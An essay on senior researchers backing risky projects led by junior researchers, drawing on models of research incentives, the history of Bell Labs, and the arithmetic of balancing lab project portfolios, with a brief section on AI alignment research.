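# Senior researchers backing long shots led by junior researchers

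## What a senior sponsor supplies and what the junior researcher risks

A long shot is a research project that will probably fail but would matter a great deal if it worked. Franzoni and Stephan (2021), in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, note that one standard reason for spending public money on science is that private companies invest too little in risky research. Such research is commonly split between two people. An established researcher contributes money, reputation and protection, and a junior researcher, usually a doctoral student, a postdoc or a recent hire, does the uncertain work.

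Suppose a tenured professor offers a first-year doctoral student the job of building an instrument that several other groups have failed to build, and says openly that the odds of success are one in ten. If the instrument works, the student has a thesis, some good papers and probably a choice of jobs. If it doesn't, the professor has lost part of one grant but still has a salary, a laboratory and other students whose projects succeeded. The student has lost four years and may have nothing to show an examiner or an employer.

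Project risk is the chance that the research fails, which here is nine in ten whoever does the work. Career risk is the chance that the researcher loses a job, a degree or a reputation because the project failed, and here it falls almost entirely on the student. The professor can reduce the career risk a good deal by promising a safer second project, plus an extra year's pay if the instrument still doesn't work after two years. The instrument's chance of working is still one in ten, but the student will now probably graduate.

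Osório (2019), in *Thea Tlsty*, interviewed a pathology professor in San Francisco whose postdocs each have two projects. The "bread-and-butter" project uses existing technology and will yield a publishable finding if done carefully. The "nose" project, which they start a couple of months after arriving, is risky and usually tackles a question of their own. If it fails, the postdoc should still have a paper. Tlsty had no safe project when she started her own laboratory. She staked everything on how cells control the copying of their genes, published nothing for several years, and learned that the people who had hired her were wondering if they had made a mistake. The work eventually proved a great success, so a slow project can endanger a career even when it succeeds.

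Full protection is hard to arrange, and *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) uses a mathematical model to explain why. In the model, a researcher chooses how risky a project to take on and how hard to work. Risk is the chance that a study done with full effort yields nothing publishable, and riskier projects give better results when they succeed. If the people handing out rewards could see effort, they would do best to reward every hard worker equally, because those who worked hard and failed were just unlucky. But scientific careers depend on publications, and a CV doesn't show whether someone without them took a risk and failed or did little work. So rewards have to favour people who publish, which discourages risky projects.

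Their numerical example makes the loss concrete. Let the average value of a publishable result equal r. With full effort, a project then yields r × (1 − r) on average, which is greatest at r = ½, where half of all projects fail and the average yield is 0.25. With effort in plain view, everyone takes that gamble and everyone receives 0.25, whether or not their own project worked. With effort hidden, the reward scheme that leaves researchers best off brings the average yield down to about 0.203, because they choose safer projects and also work less hard. These are invented numbers for identical researchers who each attempt a single study, so I wouldn't

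 read the size of the loss in real laboratories off them.

A supervisor, though, can see effort. Gross and Bergstrom grant this, but argue that university supervisors reward people according to how the wider community rates their results. A supervisor who wants to lower a junior researcher's career risk has to act differently, by continuing to fund them after a failure and telling their next employer that the failure was bad luck. A failed project also hurts the supervisor less, because a professor with eight students expects some projects to fail and relies on the others, while each student has only one.

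### What each side puts in

A sponsor is a senior researcher who goes beyond advice and commits money, standing or authority to a junior's project. Besides money, the physicist Chris Lee lists time, people, lab space and support in Slashdot's *How Scientists Know An Idea Is a Good One*, and points out that belonging to a research organisation gives nobody an automatic right to any of them. Some of what a project needs can't be bought. Tlsty's team, for example, works on human tissue, which is rare, and gets it through connections that a newcomer would struggle to make.

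*Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) found that longer grants had no detectable effect on the average researcher's willingness to take risks. But making a grant about 2.7 times as long raised willingness by roughly ten percentage points more among tenured professors than among untenured ones. A longer grant apparently does little to encourage risk-taking in researchers who may be out of a job when it ends.

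A sponsor gives a junior researcher cover, meaning funding, time, a good name, and defence against people who want results soon. A well-known co-author gets a paper in front of editors, and the sponsor can answer a manager who asks why there is nothing to see after eighteen months or a reviewer who thinks the idea is hopeless.

Most sponsors also bring research taste, or judgement about which problems and approaches are worth the time. *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle* describes interviews by the sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Jonathan Cole, who found that the scientists they interviewed had three criteria for choosing a problem, one of which was how important they believed it to be. Taste in long shots is very hard to check, because a professor with excellent judgement who backs ten projects, each with a true one-in-ten chance of success, still has about a 35% chance of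 seeing all ten fail.

The junior researcher supplies labour and often the idea. Tlsty thinks young investigators are well placed to have fresh ideas, and that senior scientists have to leave their comfort zone to do the same. The junior researcher also supplies years, which matter more at the start of a career than later, because a new PhD looks for work on the record of those few years alone. Lee holds that a doctoral student has a right to a project that produces a decent body of work within four years, which rules out one that needs eight years of construction before the first result.

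### Sponsors and mentors

The idea of a sponsor comes from research on companies. *Designing the Innovating Organization* (Galbraith, 1999), a reworking of a 1982 article, is built around the story of a field service engineer at a firm that made early text editors. Head office refused him programming materials, so he bought a cheap home computer, taught himself to program, and altered the firm's machine to match the market leader's. The engineering department called the result "cute" and impractical. A local sales manager took it to the company's president anyway, the head of European operations backed a trial with a French bank, and a marketing manager led the redesign that followed.

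Galbraith calls the engineer an idea champion (in 1982, an idea generator) and the three managers sponsors, people with the authority, resources and credibility to get an idea to its next test. In his account the two need each other because new ideas tend to come from newcomers and people at the margins, whose low status leaves them "very little to lose" but no power to act. Having little to lose is a fair description of a field engineer who could have gone back to repairing machines, but it fits a doctoral student badly, because the student has low status and could still lose a degree.

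Galbraith's sponsor backs an idea, whereas the sponsor in the later literature on promotion backs a person. Ibarra, Carter and Silva (2010), in *Why Men Still Get More Promotions Than Women*, interviewed 40 high-potential managers at one multinational and analysed surveys of more than 4,000 graduates of leading MBA programmes. More of the women had mentors, yet the men received 15% more promotions over the following two years. Ibarra and colleagues attribute this to sponsorship. A mentor can be at any level and gives advice, feedback and encouragement. A sponsor must be senior, and puts people forward for promising assignments, fights for their promotion and shields them from damaging publicity. IBM Europe treated a missed promotion as the sponsor's failure, not the candidate's. The evidence for the promotion gap is better than the evidence that sponsorship explains it, and none of it concerns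 research.

Cole (2025), in *Beyond mentorship*, applies the distinction between mentors and sponsors to universities. A mentor helps revise a manuscript or advises on winning a grant, while a sponsor introduces the author to an editor or offers a place on a grant. One person can be both, but someone who reads every draft with care and has no budget or say in hiring can do little about career risk. Cole, who relies more on argument than data, also warns that a sponsor may expect loyalty or unpaid work, and that a junior's prospects can suffer when the sponsor retires or loses power.

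Protection is the part of sponsorship that matters most for long shots, but it gets the least attention in the sponsorship literature. *Does Sponsorship Promote Equity in Career Advancement in Academic Medicine?* reviews sixteen studies and finds general agreement that sponsors use their power to open career opportunities through advocacy. Only two of the studies include protecting the junior person. Most of this work is about getting capable people promoted, but a researcher on a project with a one-in-ten chance of success needs a sponsor who will keep supporting them after it fails.

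### Why some AI alignment researchers want long shots

AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three concepts that go by that name and argue that a measure that helps with one can harm another. Alignment is also an unsolved problem. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025), who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, thought the models of that time were mostly well aligned but still expected trouble. Hubinger reasons that people can find and fix a system's mistakes as long as they can read and judge what it did, but can no longer do this once the system is smarter than they are.

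Not everyone in the field accepts this. Adrià Garriga-Alonso said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that he had quit a safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. His reason was that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. If he is right, alignment needs few long shots.

Those who think he is wrong worry partly that the field explores too few approaches. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the example of ten safety techniques that each have a one-in-ten chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but one in ten if they all fail under the same conditions. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven ways of failing and tentatively concluded, on theoretical grounds, that the techniques share many of them. On that reasoning,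 a new technique that fails under different conditions can be more valuable than a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the rest.

Staffing is lopsided as well. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on iterative alignment, which adjusts models by optimising their outputs, and between 10 and 50 on unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. The larger figure includes the teams that do the later stages of training at most AI companies, so it overstates how many people chose the approach for its safety merits. An earlier forum post, *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, criticised "putting all our eggs in a few approach baskets". But crowding doesn't prove a mistake, because researchers who start from different places and end up on the same problem may have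 found the right one.

AI agents can now do some of the work that juniors supply. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), teams of five agents looked for ways to make a small model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. Some teams started with five different human ideas, some with one shared idea, and some with none. The human ideas did not help, and the teams that started with five still drifted towards similar methods. The study covered only one small model and one kind of failure, but it suggests that varied ideas are harder to get from agents than hours of work. That would make a junior with an unusual idea relatively more valuable than before.

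### Who should carry the risk

People who support long shots disagree about who should try them. Admirers of Bell Labs, the former research arm of the telephone company AT&T, think senior people should give researchers years of protected freedom and otherwise leave them alone. Others see the academic lab as a place where students try risky projects and a few successes make up for the failures. Alignment fellowships, which are short paid programmes under a mentor, reflect the view that juniors do best within the mentor's agenda, a set of related projects based on shared assumptions about what matters and what will work. Some would rather juniors had no sponsor, so that nobody senior could veto their ideas. Others think senior researchers should take the long shots themselves, since their careers can survive a failure.

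Much of the disagreement is about whether juniors and seniors working together attempt bolder research, who bears the consequences when a long shot fails, and whether a senior's taste narrows what juniors dare to try. Most of the relevant measurements come from science in general. The evidence from alignment research so far is mainly programmes' reports on themselves.

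## The case for protected freedom: Bell Labs

Bell Labs opened in 1925, when AT&T ran most of the American telephone system. Its staff invented the transistor, wrote the Unix operating system and developed information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over imperfect lines. Gertner (2026), in *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation*, counts eleven Nobel Prizes and puts its best years between the late 1920s and the 1980s.

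The argument for protected freedom is that most attempts at something new fail and nobody can say in advance which will work, so a sponsor who demands a plausible plan and early results will mostly get small, safe projects. On this view it is better to choose people carefully, pay them for years and let them pick their own problems. In a passage reprinted in Missouri S&T's *Inventing the future at 'the idea factory'*, Gertner wrote that Mervin Kelly, who took over research at Bell Labs in 1936 and was president from 1951, let many researchers "roam free" because the odds of success were long. The venture fund 1517, which gives young people money with few conditions, published a bolder version of the argument in *Why Bell Labs worked*. The essay credits the lab's success to "radical freedom and autonomy", including the freedom to waste time and money, and presents Kelly as the researchers'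 patron rather than their employer.

Bell Labs managers could also tell whether a project had failed through bad luck or lack of effort. This addressed the problem in Gross and Bergstrom's model, where researchers play safe because the people who reward them can't see how hard they worked. In *Ethos*, Murray-Rust and Seth quote Sam Morgan, a research director, saying that people there rarely became managers without a good research record of their own. John Pierce, who joined in 1936 and rose to run a research division, did much of his managing by dropping in on laboratories unannounced, according to Gilliam's *How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right questions?*

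### Telephone money and young physicists

Bell Labs could protect long shots mostly because telephone bills funded its research. The physicist Douglas Osheroff recalled, in an interview excerpted in *Is legendary Bell Labs the US's "gold standard for innovation"?* (Corneliussen, 2013), that the regional companies running local service paid AT&T, which spent some of that money on basic research. Competitors couldn't take the customers away, so the income was steady. In *Mervin Joe Kelly*, a memoir of the labs' former president, Pierce (1975) thought that providing a service supported research far more reliably than selling products would have. AT&T also expected to be running the network decades later, so it could wait for results. Two Bell engineers described a mobile telephone system in 1947, in which small cells would reuse the same radio frequencies, but trials did not begin until the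 late 1970s, in Chicago.

Kelly still had to defend the funding. He told his superiors in 1940 that open-ended research would bring the business no immediate results but that the company should pursue it anyway. Twice he submitted his resignation to AT&T's president because important work was short of funds, and both times he got the funds.

The Depression made it easy to hire. Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great* cites a count of four research openings for physicists in the United States in 1937. Kelly had money to spend and visited universities to recruit. He talked to William Shockley at MIT, telephoned New York for permission to make an offer, and got Shockley's acceptance on the spot. Pierce came from Caltech, and James Fisk, who later became president of the Labs, came from MIT. In 1938 Kelly put Shockley and a few others in a small group and let them choose their own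 problems within semiconductor research. Kelly was head of research and they were only a few years into their careers, so this is one of the clearest examples of a senior person backing juniors on a long shot.

### Who advised the researchers and who brought them problems

Only a minority had this freedom. Gilliam puts basic researchers at 7 to 18 per cent of the staff, depending on the year and who was counting. Most of the others, largely applied researchers and development engineers, had an ordinary boss and assigned projects. Basic researchers' supervisors advised more than they directed. Kelly classed research as "non-scheduled" work and held that researchers in industry needed freedoms equal to those at a university.

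Kelly also kept researchers out of product development because he thought those who followed their inventions into it would lose touch with their field. After John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, who worked in Shockley's group, demonstrated the first transistor in late 1947, Kelly gave another manager the job of turning it into a product. Shockley went on to invent the junction transistor, a sturdier design that became the standard.

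The one hard rule Gilliam found was that researchers could not refuse a request for help, whether from a fellow researcher or an engineer in the applied departments. Helping took time from their own projects, but it was how they learned what was going wrong in the telephone system, and it gave them ideas for new basic research.

Systems engineers made up about another tenth of the technical staff. Kelly drew them from research, development and telephone operations, and they had to know both what the researchers had found and what the network needed. Gilliam imagines one who notices that the company spends the equivalent of a billion dollars a year maintaining wire in certain climates and takes the problem to the metallurgists. One former Bell chemist liked to say that an actual improvement, a plastic covering for cables, had saved more than the Labs' whole research budget for the decade in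 which his colleagues developed it.

Systems engineers could also revive an old idea. In 1966, after hearing a rumour that regulators might release more of the radio spectrum, Dick Frenkiel and Phil Porter took charge of the 1947 mobile telephone scheme. Frenkiel, who had previously worked on machines that read out the date, remembered the effort as "just two of us". They covered their office walls with maps and climbed ladders around the country to count hills. They had to work out how big a cell should be, how to split a crowded one, and how to pass a moving caller from one cell to the next.

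### Long leash, narrow fence

Gilliam calls the arrangement "long leash, narrow fence". Nobody usually told basic researchers what to work on, but the work had to have some obvious bearing on the telephone business.

Fisk said that of a thousand scientific problems, about a hundred would be interesting, and one or two would be truly rewarding both to science and to the company. Managers tried to create conditions in which researchers would settle on those one or two without being ordered to. Fisk's figures were made-up round numbers, but they show how few of the interesting problems he expected researchers to pursue. The Bell mathematician David Slepian told Pierce much the same thing, that research should be "random in the small, but not in the large."

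Pierce had found it hard to work with so little direction. In *John R. Pierce*, an oral history interview, Pierce (1979) recalled that his managers told him to do research on vacuum tubes, about which he knew almost nothing, and left him to plan it alone. He called this "close to cruel and unusual punishment". The people working nearest to him were rather secretive, but Shockley helped him a good deal, and by talking to others he learned that the company needed better tubes for its amplifiers and, as war approached, for radar. "Too much freedom is horrible," he said, and he guessed that for every person who needs more freedom, ten need more help finding their way.

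Gilliam thinks the system worked as it should here, because an able newcomer found out what was useful and did it. Pierce himself concluded that complete freedom is little help to an inexperienced person. His ten-to-one ratio is a guess, but he did very well under the system and later ran part of it, so his guess counts heavily against leaving a new researcher entirely alone.

The transistor is a good test of how freely Bell Labs researchers chose their problems. According to the essay from 1517, Kelly was absent from the first demonstration in December 1947 and did not know what Bardeen and Brattain were doing. But in the late 1930s Kelly had suggested to Shockley that the telephone company could use a solid-state switch, as Gertner explains in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Jon Gertner*. Kelly named the goal and left the method to others for about ten years. That is much less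 freedom than radical autonomy, but it may suit a junior researcher on a long shot better, because a senior person has already judged that success would matter.

Some observers doubted that even the protected researchers were free. *Business Week* wrote in 1954 that their freedom was partly "illusory", since Bell Labs chose and trained people who would do what it wanted without pressure. A Bell Labs scientist complained that the lower-ranking PhDs felt like cogs in a very large machine.

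### Davisson and Jansky

Before Kelly became head of research, a researcher's freedom depended on what he could negotiate. The physicist Clinton Davisson came to Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing company, in 1917, on wartime leave from a teaching post. He stayed after the war because he was assured of freedom to do basic research, according to the biographical memoir on the National Academy of Sciences website (2024). According to Invention & Technology, no policy gave him that freedom, and he had to persuade managers to let him study electron waves. Both accounts could be true, since he could have received a personal assurance without there being a general policy.

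Davisson and a junior colleague, Lester Germer, started with a problem the company gave them. According to a history published by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), they investigated how bombardment with positive ions affects the part of a vacuum tube that gives off electrons, a question of obvious interest to AT&T. Davisson's curiosity then took him much further, and in 1927 he showed by experiment that electrons can behave as waves. He won a Nobel Prize for this in 1937, but Germer did not share it. Davisson had chosen the long shot himself and protected both of them while they pursued it.

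Karl Jansky was a Bell Labs engineer who looked for the sources of static on transatlantic radio calls. By the spring of 1933 he had traced some of it to the centre of the Milky Way, a discovery that founded radio astronomy. He proposed building a thirty-metre dish to continue the work, but Bell Labs reassigned him. According to AIP, this was because nobody could remove that source of noise, so the company had no problem left to solve.

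Historians disagree about whether anyone ordered Jansky to stop. According to Invention & Technology, management barred him from the subject. His supervisor, Harald Friis, flatly denied this in NRAO's *Interview with Harald T. Friis, 17 February 1965* (1965), though Friis had his own reputation to protect. Kellermann and Bouton, historians of radio astronomy, point to pressure to do defence work and growing tension between Jansky and Friis, and add that astronomers showed little interest. Whichever account is right, Jansky did not get the thirty-metre dish his project needed. Even if he had permission to continue, as Friis's denial implies, it was of little use without money for the dish. Grote Reber, a young engineer and radio amateur who did not work for Bell Labs, built the first radio telescope.

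Astronomy did better at Bell Labs when the equipment already existed. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson discovered the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang with an antenna that their colleagues had built for Echo, a satellite experiment Pierce had promoted. Kelly had thought Echo a poor idea, and support for it became easier to find after he retired in 1959 and Fisk replaced him.

### Shannon and Unix

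Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, is famous for juggling and riding a unicycle down the corridors of Bell Labs. Most of those stories date from after 1948, when the theory had made him a celebrity. Before that he advised engineers and worked on gun aiming, codes and more efficient ways to carry calls. In Gilliam's view, management then rewarded him with something like the freedom of a retired professor, and he achieved comparatively little with it. When he left for MIT in 1956, he told his supervisor, Hendrik Bode, that his freedom had always seemed "something of a special favor".

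So he had the most protection once he was famous and needed it least. He did his greatest work as a junior, under the usual long leash and narrow fence. It is harder to say that total freedom spoiled him, because many people slow down after a great discovery. Physics World's *What made Bell Labs special?* (2012), a review of Gertner's book on the Labs, dates the decline in his output to after he left.

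Unix is a better case for letting juniors choose, because management had lost interest in operating systems. Over the course of 1969, Bell Labs withdrew from Multics, an ambitious operating system it was building with MIT and General Electric. Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie, both in their twenties, wanted to build a replacement. Ritchie (1980), in *The Evolution of the Unix Time-sharing System*, describes how they lobbied for a medium-sized computer for a year. Managers never quite refused until the end, when they rejected a final, very complicated proposal. He came to think the managers had been right, because his group had wanted them to spend "too much money on too few people with too vague a plan".

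Meanwhile Thompson had written a game in which the player flies a ship around the solar system, and each session cost about $75 in computer time. He found a smaller, little-used machine, a PDP-7, and he and Ritchie rewrote the game for it. To do that, they had to build their own programming tools. Thompson then added a file system that they had designed on blackboards, and the project grew into Unix.

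Morgan recalled that he refused the group's first request for a computer because the machine was too big. He wouldn't sign for the second until he had seen more of what they planned to do, so they found another director who would. By the third request, they had a good case. He called his approach "selective enthusiasm". Thompson's department head, Doug McIlroy, thought the project was a good idea, helped it past administrative obstacles and later joined in the programming.

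Here the juniors chose the problem, and their protection was a salary, time and a computer that few people wanted. They also had more than one possible sponsor, which mattered when Morgan said no. A doctoral student whose supervisor doubts a project usually can't get another professor to pay for it. It also helped that their first version needed almost no money, unlike Jansky's dish, which he could not have built from spare parts.

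### How much depended on the telephone company

These cases are famous because they succeeded. Nobody seems to have compiled a list of Bell researchers who had years of freedom and produced nothing, so we can't tell how often the approach worked or what failure did to a career. Gertner mentions some failures of judgement, including a video telephone that was too expensive and clunky for the 1960s and managers who saw no value in the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. But those were company decisions, and they don't show what happened to a physicist after five unsuccessful years.

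Patience at Bell Labs seems to have had limits. In *20% time*, a mailing-list message about working in the research area, Pike (2025) remembers light guidance and a lot of trust, and adds, "As long as you delivered, the freedom remained." Kelly used to tell recruits that they were paid for the seven and a half hours a day they spent at work, and that raises and promotions depended on what they did in the other sixteen and a half.

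The researchers did have salaries from a rich company, and Pierce stayed for thirty-five years. If a project failed, a researcher could move to another, with the same colleagues and no thesis committee to satisfy, and AT&T could absorb the loss among thousands of other projects. Few individual professors can offer that. The lab also had its pick of able people, since university jobs paid poorly and Silicon Valley did not yet exist. *How Bell Labs Won Its First Nobel Prize* describes much of the success as "historically contingent" and is sceptical of plans for a modern Bell Labs for this sort of reason.

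The break-up of the telephone monopoly is the nearest thing to an experiment on protected freedom. In 1984 a legal settlement split AT&T's local telephone business into seven regional companies. AT&T kept most of Bell Labs, and the budget could still grow, but the money now had to come from a company competing for customers. Researchers did not feel the change immediately. Begley (1988), in *Inside Bell Labs*, reported that they had never felt freer, while some of the people running laboratories were worried. Penzias, by then vice-president for research, protected the old ways for as long as he could, but in 1990 he reorganised the Labs around the near-term needs of the business. Robert Dynes, a leading expert on superconductivity, left for a university. He said that good research used to be enough at Bell, but that it was now judged by its relevance to the company's business.

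The sequence fits the view that secure income was essential, and suggests that determined managers can keep protecting researchers' freedom for about six years after that income becomes less secure. It is only one case, though, and the company's competitors, products and leaders were changing at the same time.

Defenders reply that a monopoly wasn't enough to produce a Bell Labs and may not be necessary. Telephone companies elsewhere did no comparable research, and John Mayo, a later president of the Labs, told Gertner that one could only speculate about why Kelly's generation had invested so much in the unknown. According to the essay from 1517, AT&T's revenue when it founded the Labs was under $13 billion in today's money, which Microsoft, Apple and Google all passed long ago. Kelly thought any company with at least fifty professional staff could run a strong and profitable basic research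 effort with a tenth of them.

Gilliam's more practical reply is that a new research organisation can draw a clear boundary around the problems it cares about, put its researchers in regular contact with the people who will use their results, and hire at least one systems engineer for every ten or so basic researchers. Bell had about one per basic researcher, but its telephone network was far more complicated than anything a new organisation would face. General Electric and DuPont, neither of which had a telephone monopoly, had people doing the same job under other titles.

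This is persuasive about how to help researchers find good problems, but it doesn't address who pays them through the years when nothing works, and that funding is what lowers career risk. A former Bell postdoc who commented on the 1517 essay thought the key was money sheltered from shareholders. The commenter repeated a story from a former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin, who said the company's shares fell 10% when he announced a long-term research lab. Pierce suspected that Kelly had overestimated how much industry would spend on research in future.

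Pierce also thought the organisation worked only under good leaders. Without them, he wrote, research can easily drift away from the company's purpose while the rest of the company ignores it, and systems engineers can lose touch with what is happening on either side. A supervisor who keeps a respectful distance can also miss fraud, as Bell Labs found in 2002, when it dismissed the young physicist Jan Hendrik Schön for faking data.

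## The case for the lab as a portfolio of student projects

On this view, a professor without guaranteed funding can still back ideas that would be reckless for somebody with a single project, because a lab usually has several students and postdocs. If each of them takes on a different long shot, most will fail, but one or two may succeed, and one big success can be enough to win the lab its next grant.

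Most university science is already organized in a way that suits a portfolio. *Structural Diversity in Science*, a 2022 post by the blogger cwagen, describes the standard unit as a professor with 5 to 30 students and postdocs. Doctoral students need first-author papers before they graduate, so each has a separate project that can't run for ten years. cwagen was criticizing how alike these groups are, but they have the small, separate projects under one head that a portfolio requires.

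### Ten long shots

Suppose a lab has ten students, each on a project with a 10% chance of success, and the projects succeed or fail independently. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. The lab therefore has a 65% chance of at least one success, but each student's chance is still 10%. On average the lab gets one success, and it has a 26% chance of two or more.

A larger lab is more likely to have at least one success. The chance is 19% with two students and 41% with five, and it takes 22 students to reach 90%. A new professor with two students can't count on luck evening out, and may not stay in the job long enough for it to do so.

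In *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019), O'Connor simulates labs that compete for credit, in a community where the habits of successful labs spread. Each setting ran 1,000 times for 1,000 rounds. The more credit a risky success earned, the more often risk-taking took over. But average credit alone doesn't determine whether it spreads, because risky labs differ so much in how many successes they happen to get. If risky work is also harder to fund and publish, those labs win credit even less often. A lab can therefore fail even if its head judged the odds correctly, which is one reason to also want some ordinary publications.

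### When the projects share a premise

The projects of ten students in one lab seldom succeed or fail independently, because they tend to use the same equipment and techniques and to rely on the head's opinion of how the subject works. For example, all ten projects might assume that a certain protein causes a certain disease, and that assumption might have a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each project has a 20% chance of success, and if it is false, none can succeed.

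Each student's chance is still 10%, since half of 20% is 10%. The lab's chance is 89% if the assumption is true and zero if it is false, or about 45% overall. If the head instead had five projects depend on one assumption and five on an unrelated one that is equally likely to be true, the lab's chance would rise to 56% and each student's would stay at 10%.

A shared premise does have the advantage that early failures are informative. If the students start at different times and the first five fail, the chance that the premise is true falls from 50% to about 25%, and the sixth student's chance of success falls from 10% to 5%. A head who keeps track of the failures can then give the sixth student a different project, though attachment to the hypothesis may prevent this.

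Lab heads have good reasons to end up with related projects anyway. *Portfolios of Worth* (Rushforth, Franssen and de Rijcke, 2018) summarizes a 2005 study of research groups by the sociologist Edward Hackett, who argued that heads choose lines of inquiry very carefully. They look for problems that the group can solve and that will give it a lasting identity of its own. They are also torn between repeating what the group does well and bringing in something new. On this account, heads choose risks for the good of the group and its reputation. A group usually gets a reputation by doing a lot of one kind of thing, and a lab that does this is closer to the 45% case than the 65% one.

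Rushforth and colleagues found an example in a human genetics group at a Dutch academic medical centre, one of two groups that Rushforth observed for six weeks each in 2016 and 2017. The group sequenced DNA to find the faulty genes behind rare diseases, then disabled those genes in zebrafish to study the effects. Nearly every project could use this procedure, so new ones were easy to add, and the group had published well. But geneticists thought the supply of undiscovered genes was running out, and one review predicted that they would find most of the rest by 2020. That would have hurt all the projects at once. The head had also begun testing treatments on zebrafish, which was less likely to interest the leading genetics journals but didn't depend on finding new genes.

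### One safe project and one risky one

The usual remedy for the students is to give each one a safe project and a risky one, as Tlsty does with her postdocs. She told Osório that scientists should mix safe and risky projects, just as investors should mix safe and risky holdings. Her postdocs learn to write papers and plan grants on the safe project, and to trust their own questions on the risky one. The Society Pages has published the same advice for sociology graduate students.

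In *Safety projects*, the biologist Wilke defines a safe project as one that needs only proper execution to succeed. Examples include repeating an earlier study with a larger sample, comparing competing methods, writing up a technique or piece of software, and reviewing the literature. Wilke most often sees a need for such projects among students who are four or five years in, have finished nothing and must graduate within a year.

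Even so, some apparently safe projects fail. Franssen, Scholten and colleagues (2018), in *The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation*, describe a large social science project that relied on established survey methods and existing data. One of its doctoral students made an ambitious comparison between countries, found no statistically significant relationships, and had trouble publishing.

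Suppose each student also takes on a safe project that succeeds 80% of the time, but the time it takes cuts the long shot's chance of success from 10% to 5%. The chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.95, or 19%, so the student leaves with some result 81% of the time instead of 10%. But the lab's chance of a breakthrough falls from 65% to 40%, and the head would need 21 students instead of ten to get it back to 65%.

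Ten students could divide their time in other ways. In the last row below, each student spends a quarter of their time on the safe project, and the long shot's chance of success falls by a quarter.

| How ten students spend their time | A student's chance of some result | The lab's chance of a breakthrough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone on a long shot only | 10% | 65% |
| Everyone half on a safe project, half on a long shot | 81% | 40% |
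| Five on safe projects only, five on long shots only | 80% for five, 10% for the other five | 41% |
| Everyone a quarter on a safe project, the rest on a long shot | 82% | 54% |

A head who thinks only about the lab's total has no reason to prefer the second row to the third, because the two are almost the same by that measure. They are very different for the students, because in the third row each of five students has a 90% chance of having nothing.

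The last row is probably optimistic, although a review or a comparison of methods might fit into a quarter of a student's time. The long shot's chance of success may also not fall in proportion to the hours spent on it. An instrument that takes four years of full-time work has no chance at half time, but an idea that a student can test in a few months may lose very little. A student who can find out within a year whether an idea is hopeless can also try three in a row, with a 27% chance that at least one works.

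The length of the degree matters for the same reason. A lab head writing in University Affairs spent five and a half years on a PhD and valued having time to fail and still graduate. The lab head's own students now have three to four years, and the lab head finds that everyone needs a safe, publishable story first and treats anything else as a bonus. In a programme that short, a student may drop the risky project whenever the safe one runs late.

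### Telling bad luck from idleness

This arithmetic assumes that students will agree to take long shots and work hard on them. Gross and Bergstrom's model gives a reason to doubt this, since its scientists choose safe projects when the community can't see how hard they work. Economists call this a hidden-action problem, in which one party pays another for work it can't watch.

If the community could see how hard researchers work, it could pay all hard workers the same, even if it couldn't tell which projects were risky. Researchers whose pay doesn't depend on their results have no reason to avoid the gamble that is best for science.

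Paying researchers for publications gives them a strong incentive to choose safe projects, as two simple pay schemes show. Gross and Bergstrom don't work out these results, but both follow from the assumptions of their numerical example, in which the best project for science fails half the time. If every publication earns the same, the researcher does best to choose the safest project available, which in the example is worth nothing. If each publication earns what it is worth to science, the researcher chooses a project that fails one time in three, which is still too cautious.

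Getting researchers all the way to a half requires rewarding great discoveries so heavily that researchers without one receive very little. A planner who cared only about output could do this in the example. But scientists largely decide for themselves what to reward, and they are better off accepting somewhat less discovery in return for more security. Research Information's *Why do researchers often prefer safe over risky projects?* quotes Gross and Bergstrom's conclusion that the shortage of risky research is not evidence of institutional or personal failings.

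Gross and Bergstrom prove that hidden effort makes research too cautious when effort changes only the chance of a publishable result. When effort also improves the quality of what is published, they have a numerical example that points the same way but no proof. They acknowledge that real scientists, unlike those in the model, can combine risky projects with safer ones and can often get something useful from a failure. So the model describes a student with a single thesis project better than it describes that student's supervisor.

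A lab head who watches the work every day may be able to avoid the problem. In the model, excess caution does not arise when effort is visible, and a professor with ten students can tolerate a few failures. Such a professor should be able to promise every hard-working student the same support however their project turns out, and then encourage the boldest projects worth trying.

This last step is an inference that Gross and Bergstrom don't make, and they doubt that supervisors depart much from the community's verdict. It is most convincing for things the head of a lab controls, such as a stipend, a bench, a second project or an extra year. Examiners and future employers did not see the student working, and the head can influence them only through a letter of recommendation. They will stop believing a professor who says that every failed student worked hard and was unlucky.

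Such letters are especially necessary for long shots, because a long shot's failure is almost useless as evidence about the person. Bardsley (1999), in *The optimal management of research portfolios*, makes this point about publicly funded agricultural research. Failure is expected when a project has a 10% chance of success, but informative when it has a 90% chance. Suppose half the students in a lab work hard and the other half do nothing, so that their projects never succeed. The chance that a student worked hard is still 47% after a 10% project fails, but only 9% after a 90% project fails.

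A student who finishes a safe project has shown people outside the lab that they can do research, so the failure of a long shot counts for little against them. Wilke would rather hire someone with one research article and a review than someone with just the article.

Bardsley also addresses the choice between the second and third rows of the table. Managers need to reward results to get effort, but strong rewards frighten people whose income depends on one risky project. Giving the same person several projects reduces that fear. Bardsley therefore argues for spreading risk "at the branches of the organisation, not at the roots", so that each laboratory manager has a mix and head office has no need to balance one laboratory against another. Bardsley stops at laboratory managers. Applying the same reasoning to students implies that each student should have a mix, which is Tlsty's rule. This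 reasoning counts against a lab where each student has one long shot and only the professor has ten.

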